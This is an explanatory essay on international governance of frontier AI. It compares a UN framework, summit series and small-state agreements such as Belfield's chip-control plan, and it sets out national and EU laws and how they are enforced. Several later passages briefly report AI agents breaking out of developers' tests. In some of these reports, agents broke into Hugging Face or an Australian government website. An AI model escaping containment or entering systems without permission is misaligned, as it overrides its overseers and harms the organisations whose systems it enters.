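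The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. Countries would get help to implement these. Gill said it would be a structure on which countries could build their own safety systems, not a treaty or a regulation. Guterres also did not assume that one approach would suit everyone. He wanted comparable assessments, common terms and shared lessons from serious incidents, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026).

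The proposal would align national laws rather than replace them. If governments finished it by November 2027, they would have an agreed text, but companies would have no new legal duties. The text could still help countries that are drafting laws now if it contained actual test methods and definitions. General principles would be easier to agree on within a year but would help those countries much less.

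Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, too early to see the proposal through. UN members had not chosen his successor when he spoke, but he promised to recommend the issue to whoever follows him. HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. That judgement may be too harsh for this proposal, since a voluntary framework would constrain them less than regulation, but their rivalry could easily delay a common approach to testing.

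### Whether a single negotiation saves time

The UN's universal membership gives it legitimacy but does not make it quick. Part of the argument for its speed is that one negotiation could replace many. If each pair of the UN's 193 members had to agree on whether to accept each other's safety tests, they would need 18,528 separate agreements (193 × 192 / 2). A common testing method could replace them all.

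A single UN agreement would save far less negotiation than the number of possible agreements between pairs of countries suggests. Few countries can evaluate frontier models, and ten countries would need only 45 such agreements, which they could negotiate at the same time. A negotiation among 193 governments, however, can stall over a dispute between two of them. A common text might save a small government from drafting a law from scratch, but that government can already copy parts of the EU's or California's. In each case, its own parliament still has to act.

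Sharing scientific work is a better argument for the United Nations. The advisory body considers pooling knowledge "most efficient at the global level", because countries would otherwise pay for the same research several times over. Governments can use the Scientific Panel's findings without ratifying anything, and the Panel published its first report within five months of its appointment. Countries with few experts gain the most, while governments that already have their own evaluators gain less. Marivate's point about language also means some testing has to happen locally.

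Supporters also cite the UN's record. Writing in Philstar (2024), rapporteurs of the advisory body called the response to AI one of the fastest and most robust in living memory, counting from Guterres's request for recommendations barely a year earlier. The advisory body's report gives an earlier starting point of 2020, when a UN roadmap proposed such a group. The group did not form until October 2023. The UN then moved quickly, partly because its members agreed to so little. Chesterman, who worked on the same report, recalls "no appetite and even less money" for ambitious institutions when UN members met in 2024.

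Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in July 2026 that governments should not wait for all 193 members, according to Donmez: "We don't have to wait to set up a global governance structure." She was talking mainly about protecting children from AI, but added that groups of countries could help shape AI governance before a global framework existed, as they had on climate change and human rights. The Finnish and Norwegian call took this approach. It started with 22 leaders in September, and by the Bridgetown summit it had the support of 32 states and the European Commission. A coalition like this can act sooner because it does not need everyone's consent, but it gives up the UN's main claim to legitimacy.

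## The case for regular summits and agreements among a few states

Supporters of summits and small-group agreements would settle for fewer countries if that produced an agreement sooner. But a summit doesn't have to be small, and a few states can reach an agreement without one. Britain invited 27 countries and the EU to Bletchley, while France expected more than 90 countries in Paris. The most detailed proposals combine the two approaches, with a core of leading countries using the summits to agree on safety rules.

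### What a fixed date does

A summit gives ministries and companies a deadline. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) calls the early summits a "forcing function" that pushed companies to prioritise frontier safety and governments to act. A minister who has to appear beside other ministers needs something to announce, and officials can use that to get a stalled decision out of their own government. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to present their risk management plans at the Paris summit nine months later. Missing that date would have embarrassed them in front of governments that might regulate them.

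A deadline can also change only the timing of an announcement. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the United States issued an executive order on AI just before Bletchley. The summit may have set the date, but it probably didn't cause the order. Velasco and colleagues also have some stake in a favourable assessment. Henry de Zoete, one of the memo's lead writers, led the British government's work on Bletchley, and two co-authors worked at Google DeepMind.

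Heads of government can settle questions that officials can't, because they can overrule a ministry or trade a concession on AI for one on another subject. The officials who prepare a summit can use its visibility to win commitments from other countries. But leaders can also ignore their officials' work. In May 2026, the G7 updated its framework for developers to report how they manage AI risks. The leaders' texts from the G7 summit in Évian a month later did not mention it, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

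Company executives can also attend summits. Velasco, in *The AI Summit Series*, argues that the Seoul pledges could not have come from a forum centred on states, such as the G7. That contrast has since weakened, because France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies to a working lunch with the G7 leaders at Évian. Executives know what their companies can deliver and can promise it on the spot, but attending also gives them a chance to shape the rules they will have to follow. Other groups have less access. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* asks the next host to involve civil society in designing the agenda instead of giving it last-day slots in out-of-the-way rooms.

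A summit text also needs no ratification, so governments can start acting on it the next day, and the following summit can check whether they and the companies did. Belfield would first check whether companies have published the documents they promised, which is easiest, and then compare those documents with what independent testers find. No one has been formally assigned this job. GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* urged the Paris organisers to track earlier commitments, and after New Delhi a non-profit, Partnership on AI, promised to do so in *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*. A non-profit can publish a list of broken promises but can't make a company hand over evidence.

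### Why a few states might be enough

The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to figures from the UN's Scientific Panel that Tanner and colleagues cite. Rules that those two governments agreed on and enforced would cover most frontier development. Belfield estimates that regulators would need to watch only five to ten very large companies.

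Even fewer companies make the chips. Belfield writes that many steps in producing the most advanced AI chips each depend on one to three companies, and that the key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. By comparison, each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

These facts support agreements among different groups of states. An agreement among the countries that develop frontier models has to include China, while one among the countries that control the chips can leave China out and use the supply as leverage over everyone else. Much of the disagreement between small-group proposals is about which of these groups to choose.

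Supporters add that a small agreement can grow. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began with safeguards that covered only research reactors and small power reactors. It now has 178 members and carries out intrusive inspections. Pax Silica, a US-led group on chip and mineral supply chains, started in December 2025 and gained ten partners at a single meeting in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. However, its declaration is non-binding, and several participants in a Brookings discussion questioned what it had to offer. States' willingness to join a group of chip suppliers is also weak evidence that they would accept safety rules in order to join.

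### Belfield's four institutions

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has proposed one of the fullest designs for an agreement among a few states. He models two of its parts on the IAEA and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that don't comply with IAEA safeguards. Each part of the design starts with modest steps.

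| Part | What it does | Early steps | Later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Each government oversees its own developers | Companies report large training runs, security measures and test results | Regulators approve training runs and releases, and audit data centres |
| International AI Agency | Aligns national rules and checks compliance | National AI safety institutes test models and share methods; summits agree safeguards | The agency monitors compliance and inspects data centres |
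| Secure Chips Agreement | Limits exports of the most advanced AI chips to compliant countries | Chip makers and large buyers record every transfer in a registry | Members cut off countries that the agency has not found compliant |
| US-led allied partnership | Builds frontier models jointly | Allies and companies fund a pilot computing cluster | Private frontier projects join, and the partnership shares some evidence with rivals |

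Domestic regulation comes first because the agency would otherwise have no rules to align. Belfield would apply it only above a computing threshold of about 10²⁶ operations, so that most developers would notice no change. To find secret training runs, an auditor could send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A late response might mean that the chip was busy with an undeclared run, but it would not reveal the content of the work. A company that refused oversight could not buy enough chips to train a frontier model.

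Once national institutes have tested the same generation of models, they will probably find that their methods differ. The institutes would then handle the technical details among themselves, and governments would use the summits to agree on policy. In Seoul, governments said they would work to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe. Belfield wants later summits to make these thresholds explicit and attach requirements to them. For example, governments might agree that a developer whose model reaches a certain capability must protect it against theft by a foreign state. Countries would each put the requirement into their own law, and the agency would later check that they had done so.

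Under the chip agreement, a country that broke the rules would lose access to new advanced chips. These chips go out of date within a few years at most, so a country could not stockpile enough to ignore the rules for long. Manufacturers could build in a location check that measures how long a chip takes to respond to a signal. A chip smuggled from Europe to China would respond slightly too late. Members would begin with the registry and add these hardware features as new generations of chips came out.

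The partnership goes well beyond regulation. Belfield compares it to the programme that built the F-35 fighter jet, in which allies shared the costs but the United States led. The partnership could eventually get priority access to the newest chips, reducing the number of frontier projects from about four to perhaps one. Belfield ranks it above private and national projects for legitimacy and safety but below them for feasibility, and he acknowledges that it would concentrate power.

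US policy has since moved away from the first part of the plan. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, but this is voluntary, and the order rules out mandatory licensing. The shared testing in Belfield's plan looks more achievable because, according to Tanner and colleagues, five large developers have testing agreements with the US government's AI standards centre. An agency could help align those tests, but it could align US approvals for training runs only if the US required such approvals.

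Belfield also expects China to stay outside the agency because of its rivalry with the United States, objections to chip controls and Western fears of espionage. The plan would then rely on those controls to keep Chinese developers behind the frontier. He judged in 2024 that China was years, if not decades, from making comparable chips. But participants in the Brookings discussion said several firms were already turning to Chinese models when US ones were too expensive or hard to get. If Chinese models stay close to the frontier, the agreement will miss some of the models that are most important to cover.

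The plan also assumes that progress will keep depending on huge amounts of computing power, and Belfield says his case would be much weaker if it didn't. The recent shift towards using more computing power to generate answers weakens the chip agreement less than it weakens training thresholds, because running models at large scale also takes advanced chips.

### Other ways to build a small group

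Velasco and colleagues propose a core group that includes the United States and China. It would meet on a permanent track for advanced AI within the summit series. Countries would qualify through their AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, expertise or regulation. The memo lists 16 possible members. Leading companies could attend as observers. A second track, open to more countries, would cover uses of AI in the public interest.

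This group would have no inspectors and could not cut off anyone's supply of chips. That makes it easier for China to join, and GovAI describes the summits as the only AI forum to have involved both China and the United States from the start. But China did not join the Seoul Declaration, so taking part in the summits has not guaranteed its signature. The group is also larger than one would expect from the argument for it. Six of the 16 seats would go to the EU and its member states, while two countries hold about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers.

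Another approach is to certify countries. Belfield describes a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an International AI Organisation. Trager also helped lead the work on the summit memo. The organisation would be modelled on the UN agencies for aviation and shipping and on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. It would check whether a country's regulation meets a shared standard, whereas Belfield's agency would also check individual companies and data centres. Certification would require fewer inspectors and expose fewer secrets, which could matter a great deal to governments that treat AI as a military asset. But it would rely on each national regulator to report honestly on its own companies, and a government might protect a developer it considered vital. Belfield sees the two approaches as points on a spectrum. He adds that the bodies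 Trager's group used as models are not backed by a non-proliferation treaty.

### Changing hosts and a missing secretariat

A summit deadline works best when everyone knows what is due, but the hosts have kept changing the agenda. Bletchley dealt with the safety of advanced AI. Seoul added innovation and inclusivity, and Paris had five workstreams, with safety as one part of one of them. Chesterman writes that many attendees saw Paris more as a trade show promoting AI than as a forum on managing it. New Delhi then shifted towards implementation and development, according to CSIS's *Outcomes from the India AI Summit* (2026). US initiatives there included technical assistance for other countries and a plan to build those countries' companies into American AI systems, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. These changes made later hosts less likely to raise the pledges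 that companies had made at Seoul.

The broader agendas gave countries without frontier developers a reason to come, but Velasco objects that senior people can't engage seriously with five workstreams at one meeting and will skip a summit that looks like all the others.

The gaps between summits have also grown, from about six months between Bletchley and Seoul to nine before Paris and twelve before New Delhi. Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027. It had set no date when it announced this, but IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* reported speculation about July, which would make the next gap 17 months. At the doubling rates in the Scientific Panel's report, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete would grow by a factor of 5 to 19 in that time. But governments need time to carry out one set of promises before they make another, so Velasco and colleagues recommend a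 yearly summit with a smaller technical meeting in between.

Belfield proposes a permanent secretariat to provide continuity. It would work under each host, keep talks going between summits and check that companies were honouring their commitments. Velasco and colleagues, who include Belfield, prefer a small staff that stays from one summit to the next and works alongside the host's own team, because a fully independent office would take longer to negotiate and one placed in an existing organisation could drive countries away. China, for instance, does not belong to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that has served other AI initiatives. They also want past, current and future hosts to plan together, and the core group to set the agenda of the advanced AI track for several years. Writing alone, Velasco also proposes working groups that would continue between summits.

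Governments have been slow to take this up. *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*, by Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues, asked for a long-term roadmap before the Seoul summit. The January 2025 memo suggested naming the next three hosts and starting on a secretariat within six months. Eighteen months later, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) found that governments had announced hosts through 2028, but that the secretariat was still ad hoc and hosts still drove the agendas. Naming hosts was easier because it required no one to give up control. A permanent staff and a fixed safety track would limit a host's freedom to shape its summit, and that freedom is part of why presidents and prime ministers want to hold one.

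### Those outside, and how much the insiders promise

None of the 16 countries and bodies on the memo's list is from Africa or Latin America, although Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were all at Bletchley. These countries could still attend the second track, but the core group would negotiate the rules on advanced AI without them. Belfield's chip agreement would go further and punish outsiders. He accepts that it could face the same complaint as the NPT, that it unfairly allows some countries a dangerous capability and denies it to others. He also thinks the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many advanced chips, could resent it.

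Outsiders can also form their own group. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. No Western country joined, and some participants in the Brookings discussion dismissed the organisation as mostly for show. Several worried that it and Pax Silica would split AI governance into a Chinese camp and an American one. After Washington held up an Anthropic release, even many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to US frontier models.

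Chesterman discusses a more hopeful account by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in which small, like-minded groups settle norms that later become the basis for wider cooperation. Maas accepts that this may fragment the rules. Chesterman replies that the process takes time, which people outside the group may not have. Velasco and colleagues would reduce the risk of fragmentation through regular contact between the summits and the UN. The summits would concentrate on advanced AI and the UN on broader digital questions.

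Governments can also agree quickly at summits because the declarations commit them to little. A government that signs one can change its mind after an election without withdrawing from anything. Belfield's agency and chip agreement would be much harder to ignore, but they would need inspectors, export rules and domestic laws in several countries. He expects his proposed institutions to take years or decades to build. His first check on companies could start much sooner because it wouldn't require a treaty.

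## The case for leaving the lead to national law

Belfield's plan starts with domestic regulation. Supporters of national law start there too, but some would postpone the international stages and others would drop them. Their simplest argument is that a government can fine a developer, inspect its offices or order it to withdraw a model, while a summit or the General Assembly can only ask governments to do so. The United States needed nobody's consent to issue the June 2026 directive that led Anthropic to switch off two models.

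A few laws could also cover most frontier development, since nearly all of it takes place in the United States and China. This is a much better argument for American and Chinese law than for national law in general. Kenya's parliament has similar formal powers over companies on its territory, but no frontier developer is based there. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* questions whether treaties could or should regulate something as widespread as AI, which affects everything from homework to nuclear war. That doubt is weaker for frontier models, because so few companies build them.

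People who want national law to lead disagree about how much law there should be. The US government wants little regulation and would oppose a global regulator no matter how quickly it could start work. Others want strict rules soon and fear that treaty talks would delay them.

### The US government's argument from sovereignty

At a Security Council debate in September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* continues the quotation with "in global governance of AI", but Axios (2025) has "and global governance of AI", which would reject global governance itself as well as centralized control. Five months later in New Delhi, he took the broader position explicitly. The White House's *Remarks by Director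 Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

His main reason is self-determination. He said in New Delhi that AI governance should serve the needs of particular people "and so it must be local". In September 2026 he told the Security Council that Americans' representatives would legislate for Americans and that other governments "should do the same", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. Voters can remove national legislators who pass an AI law they dislike, but no electorate can remove the General Assembly. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also wanted decisions to rest with "governments accountable to the people they serve", though he was asking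 for international cooperation.

Voters have less control over frontier AI than this suggests. Americans can vote out members of Congress who pass a bad law, but people in other countries who suffer its effects cannot, and China does not hold competitive national elections. UN diplomats, for their part, answer to governments, many of which are elected.

Kratsios considers central control dangerous in itself. In 2025 he warned that overregulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". He added in New Delhi that focusing on speculative risks protects established companies and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. He also doubts that the Security Council knows enough about AI. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he told it in 2026, urging it to share best practices that help countries build their own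 capacity. The objection is fair, but it also applies to most national governments, since the Scientific Panel found that even advanced economies lack technical staff.

These arguments are strongest against a world regulator with power over companies, and Guterres's proposed framework would not create one. Kratsios also dismisses weaker efforts as "purely symbolic", but a common test method could be useful without binding anyone.

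The United States also has commercial and strategic reasons for its position. Kratsios wants other countries to build on American chips and models, and CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes an ambition to make American AI the global benchmark. Under its AI Action Plan, the administration aims to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Kratsios promises that partner countries will own their infrastructure and keep sensitive data at home. But American companies would still decide how to train the models, and Washington could restrict access to them, which would leave much of the governance outside the partner countries' control.

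A government can also defend its right to legislate and then not use it. The measures Kratsios listed when he told the Council what Washington had done were testing with developers, clearinghouses for cybersecurity flaws and clearer guidance on existing law-enforcement powers, none of which is a new statute. President Trump has argued that the country needs no new AI-specific regulation, according to The Indian Express, although Kratsios said in February that the administration would support legislators working on a national framework for issues such as child protection and censorship. If Congress passes nothing, national law will consist of state laws such as California's and the general law that Dickinson prefers.

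### Strict laws first

Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, called international cooperation on AI "premature" in the title of a *Foreign Affairs* essay at the end of 2023. In the passage OODA Loop reproduced, she listed that autumn's diplomatic efforts, including a non-binding G7 code and the Bletchley pledges, and described the EU's AI Act as a pioneering law that would set a global standard.

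Treaty talks could delay strict national laws by giving opponents an excuse. A government that dislikes a bill can say it is waiting for the international text, and a company can praise a global solution while lobbying against the only bill likely to pass. The wait could also be very long. Chatham House thinks substantive international governance may emerge only in response to a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse than coordinating. If so, a parliament that waits for a treaty may not act until after a crisis has begun.

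In the best-known case, negotiating the Council of Europe's AI convention evidently did not stop the EU from passing its AI Act. This gives little support to the fear that international talks delay legislation. But the EU had started early and already had a proposal to defend. A government without a bill could more easily use the talks as a reason not to write one.

Some supporters of strict national law also want treaties, including the legislators who signed the call for international red lines. They want national law to come first because it protects people while treaty talks continue and gives negotiators a tested text to work from.

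### Learning from different laws

In 1932 the US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory, trying new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Brookings similarly argues that decentralised AI governance is better suited to new and complex problems. China, for instance, has rules on algorithms and training data and requires labels on AI-generated content. The EU sets a lower computing threshold for the most powerful models than California does. After a few years, regulators could compare how many harmless models the lower threshold caught and how many dangerous ones the higher threshold missed, which they could not do under a single global rule.

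But an experiment teaches little if nobody measures the results, and the Scientific Panel found few attempts to do so. Companies can also spoil the comparison by following one country's rule everywhere, because then no country is left without it. Supporters of national law often cite both the value of experiments and the spread of strict rules, but that spread makes the experiments less informative. Brandeis's assurance about risk is also doubtful here, because if one country tries a lax rule and an AI agent escapes, the damage may occur in another country.

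### How one market's rules spread

Legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, explained how EU law can change companies' conduct worldwide without a treaty. She restated the conditions in *Exporting Standards* (2014). The market has to be large enough that companies would rather comply than leave, and its regulators need the staff and powers to enforce the rules. They also need the political will to make the rules strict, because a company that meets the strictest standard can usually sell under looser ones too.

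The rules also have to cover something that cannot easily move. Investors can take their capital elsewhere, but consumers mostly stay where they are, so a company that wants to sell to Europeans has to follow European law. Lastly, making different versions for different markets must be impractical or unprofitable. If a looser version of a product would earn a company an extra €30 million a year outside the EU but cost €50 million a year to maintain, the company would do better to sell the EU version everywhere.

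Bradford calls this the "de facto" Brussels effect, because companies change what they do while other countries' laws stay the same. It becomes "de jure" when those countries adopt the EU standard in law. Companies that have already paid to comply often lobby for such laws at home, so that local competitors have to bear the same costs.

Frontier AI only partly meets the last condition. Training a large model is so expensive that developers have good reason not to train a separate one for each market, so a rule about training could easily spread. Publication duties spread too, since anyone can read a safety report that a developer publishes for California. But a developer can add a label or block a feature based on the user's location, so rules about labels and features can stay local.

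The evidence from recent cases is mixed. The US directive to Anthropic had worldwide effects because the company could not separate foreign users from Americans. But it was an American order about access, and it does not show that European safety standards spread to other countries.

Other companies have treated Europe separately. Meta's terms for Llama 4, released in April 2025, withheld rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from individuals and companies based in the EU. Europeans could still use products that others built on those models. Apple kept its Apple Intelligence features off iPhones in the EU until spring 2025, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Bradford had written that companies could rarely afford to give up the EU market. Meta and Apple both stayed in that market, but they showed that a developer can withhold or delay one product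 there instead of changing it worldwide.

Foreign governments may also have more influence over EU law than Bradford expected. She thought they could do little to restrain it and that the main limits would come from within the Union. Leicht writes in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that American pressure has had some success in obstructing efforts like the AI Act. This is one commentator's judgement, but if he is right, companies have less reason to follow EU rules worldwide, because Brussels may soften them.

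Similar laws elsewhere do not prove that the Brussels effect is working. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's in placing heavier duties on riskier uses, but Korean legislators may have copied an idea they liked. Showing Bradford's de jure effect would require evidence that companies adjusted to the EU's rules and then lobbied for them in Seoul.

### When national laws conflict

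The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, thinks countries need to manage the differences between their rules to cooperate on AI. According to Lawfare, American developers face an increasingly complex set of domestic and foreign laws and voluntary commitments.

Many of these differences cost developers money but don't put the laws in conflict. If one country wants an incident report within three days and another within fifteen, a developer can send both within three. Laws conflict when one requires what another forbids. If a European regulator had demanded in June 2026 that its own staff test one of Anthropic's suspended models, the company might have been unable to obey both governments.

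Mutual recognition, in which each country accepts the other's tests or approvals even though their laws differ, would remove much of the duplication. The EU built part of its single market on this principle after a 1979 court ruling that Germany could not exclude a French blackcurrant liqueur for containing too little alcohol under German rules. Britain might similarly accept an American institute's test of a new frontier model and apply British law to the result, so the developer would not have to repeat the test.

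Mutual recognition works only if the countries trust each other's regulators. If one country tests carelessly, developers can get approval there and use it everywhere else, and countries would again compete to weaken their rules. Mutual recognition also cannot resolve a direct conflict between national rules, such as a foreign demand for access that US security rules prohibit.

Shared technical standards would make the test results easier to trust. A standard could specify how to measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and leave each legislature to decide how much is too much. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Security Council in September 2026 for common standards on testing, and that Britain said it would seek a single set of global standards when it leads the G20 in 2027.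 The US position leaves some room for technical work. Kratsios announced an initiative in New Delhi for industry-led standards on AI agents. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that State Department official Jacob Helberg was sceptical of supranational bodies but open to closer work on some shared threats.

Supporters of national law who rely on common standards have accepted part of the case for international coordination, because somebody has to bring countries together to write those standards. National testing institutes or existing standards organisations could do this instead of the UN, and each parliament would keep control of its own country's law.

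### Weak rules and foreign developers

Separate national laws could allow the race to the bottom that Guterres fears, but Bradford argues that such races have been rarer than critics expected. Companies did not move in large numbers to countries with lax pollution rules, and trade has often raised standards. For example, manufacturers that wanted to sell in California applied its strict rules to everything they made.

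A large market gets this power from sales, though, and some of the most worrying risks arise before a model is sold. Europe can decide which models a company may sell there, wherever the company is based, but it has less control over how the company trains and tests models elsewhere. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, came from a test, not from a product on sale. Europe could refuse to admit models from developers with poor containment, which would give them a reason to improve, but it could not have stopped that test as directly as the US government could.

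Governments may also weaken their rules even if no company threatens to move. Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States had to win the AI race with China. A government that believes this will hesitate to delay its own developers unless its rival does the same. National law can do little about that pressure, because it comes from what the other country might do.

A country has limited power over foreign developers even after it has been harmed. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files. Australia could investigate under its own criminal law or restrict the company's sales, but it would need American cooperation to inspect OpenAI's offices in California.

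Users can also get around strict safeguards by choosing a foreign model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable US tools had more restrictions. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, a national regulator may have no local seller to fine.

### Countries with little market power

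Bradford describes foreign governments as "passive spectators" while markets spread EU rules. Countries with small markets are even weaker, because they cannot set the standard or retaliate effectively. In 2025, Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, asked the Security Council for a global framework to limit the harm from a few countries and companies holding so much power over everyone else.

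Kratsios proposes that such countries adopt American technology quickly and develop their own alongside it, with help from US development finance and technical volunteers. This could give them better services and more expertise, but not a vote on American law. They could also copy the EU's rules or accept its test results at little cost, though the rules might not cover the languages and uses that matter most to them.

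Small countries could gain more influence by legislating together. Estonia has fewer than 1.5 million people, so few developers would redesign a model to satisfy Estonian law alone. But as an EU member, Estonia helps write rules for a market of about 450 million. Caribbean or African countries could combine their markets in the same way, but they would first have to agree on common rules and a body to enforce them.

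## How long binding AI rules take in national and EU law

Supporters of national law say that it arrives sooner than international rules and binds companies directly. Since 2021, governments have taken between 4 and 40 months to bring the main AI laws into force, and regulators have so far done little to enforce them against frontier developers.

The table counts time from the month of each law's first published proposal and gives the months elapsed in brackets. California appears twice because SB 53 followed the vetoed SB 1047.

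| Law | First proposal | Agreed text | Legal force | Main duties on developers apply | First enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's measures on generative AI | April 2023 | July 2023 (3) | August 2023 (4) | August 2023 (4) | By June 2025 (26 at most) |
| California's SB 53 alone | January 2025 | September 2025 (8) | January 2026 (12) | January 2026 (12) | None made public |
| SB 53, counting from SB 1047 | February 2024 | September 2025 (19) | January 2026 (23) | January 2026 (23) | None made public |
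| South Korea's AI Basic Act | May 2024 | December 2024 (7) | January 2026 (20) | January 2026 (20) | Fines suspended for at least the first year |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 (9) | January 2027 (22) | January 2027 (22) | Not yet possible |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 (37) | August 2024 (40) | August 2025 (52) | August 2026 (64), information requests only |

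### What the Asian and American laws require

China was fastest because no parliament had to vote. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and issued the final version with six other agencies three months later. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must use lawfully obtained training data and keep forbidden content out of their models' answers. If a service could sway public opinion, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and register the algorithm. The final rules exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the public in China, so they would not cover an agent that escaped during an internal test.

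In June 2025 the regulator said that a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 apps, mini-programs and agents. No frontier developer appears to have paid a fine.

California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company like Anthropic. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in its latest funding round, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down.

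New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish safety plans, but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and the governor signed it six months later after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. Legislators wrote those changes into an amending bill in early 2026. The state cannot penalise anyone for breaking the main duties until January 2027. Illinois has also taken up frontier AI in SB 315, which is too recent to have an enforcement record.

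South Korea's act requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to identify and reduce risks and to monitor safety incidents. A company that ignores an order to correct a violation can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000), but the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The 20 months in the table leave out earlier AI bills, which legislators had introduced since 2020 and which lapsed when the parliament's term ended in May 2024.

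### Enforcement of the EU's AI Act

The EU took longest, but its regulator can do much more. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses systemic risk, the developer must also test it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market in August 2025.

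Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models itself and order a developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have a model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

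The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken out of their tests. The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg's sources in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission itself said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It has not announced a fine or a finding that either company broke the AI Act.

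The Commission may also find that the Act does not cover these incidents. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not apply to the break-ins. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument, that the companies had not properly assessed the risks of their internal research.

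If the lawyers who doubt the Commission's authority are right, the EU took more than five years to reach enforcement with rules that miss some of the most serious incidents so far. Even if the Commission wins, a penalty could take years. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened a case against the social network X within months of that law's duties taking effect in 2023, but imposed no fines in the first year. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening the case. At that pace, an AI case opened in January 2027 would produce a fine in early 2029, nearly eight years after the Commission proposed the AI Act.

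### Bills that failed and laws that changed

The table includes only laws that passed, but most AI bills do not pass. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, or about 12%, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The association lobbies for a single national standard, and a large number of state bills helps its case. Most of these bills had nothing to do with frontier models, so the 12% is at best a rough guide to how often frontier AI bills pass.

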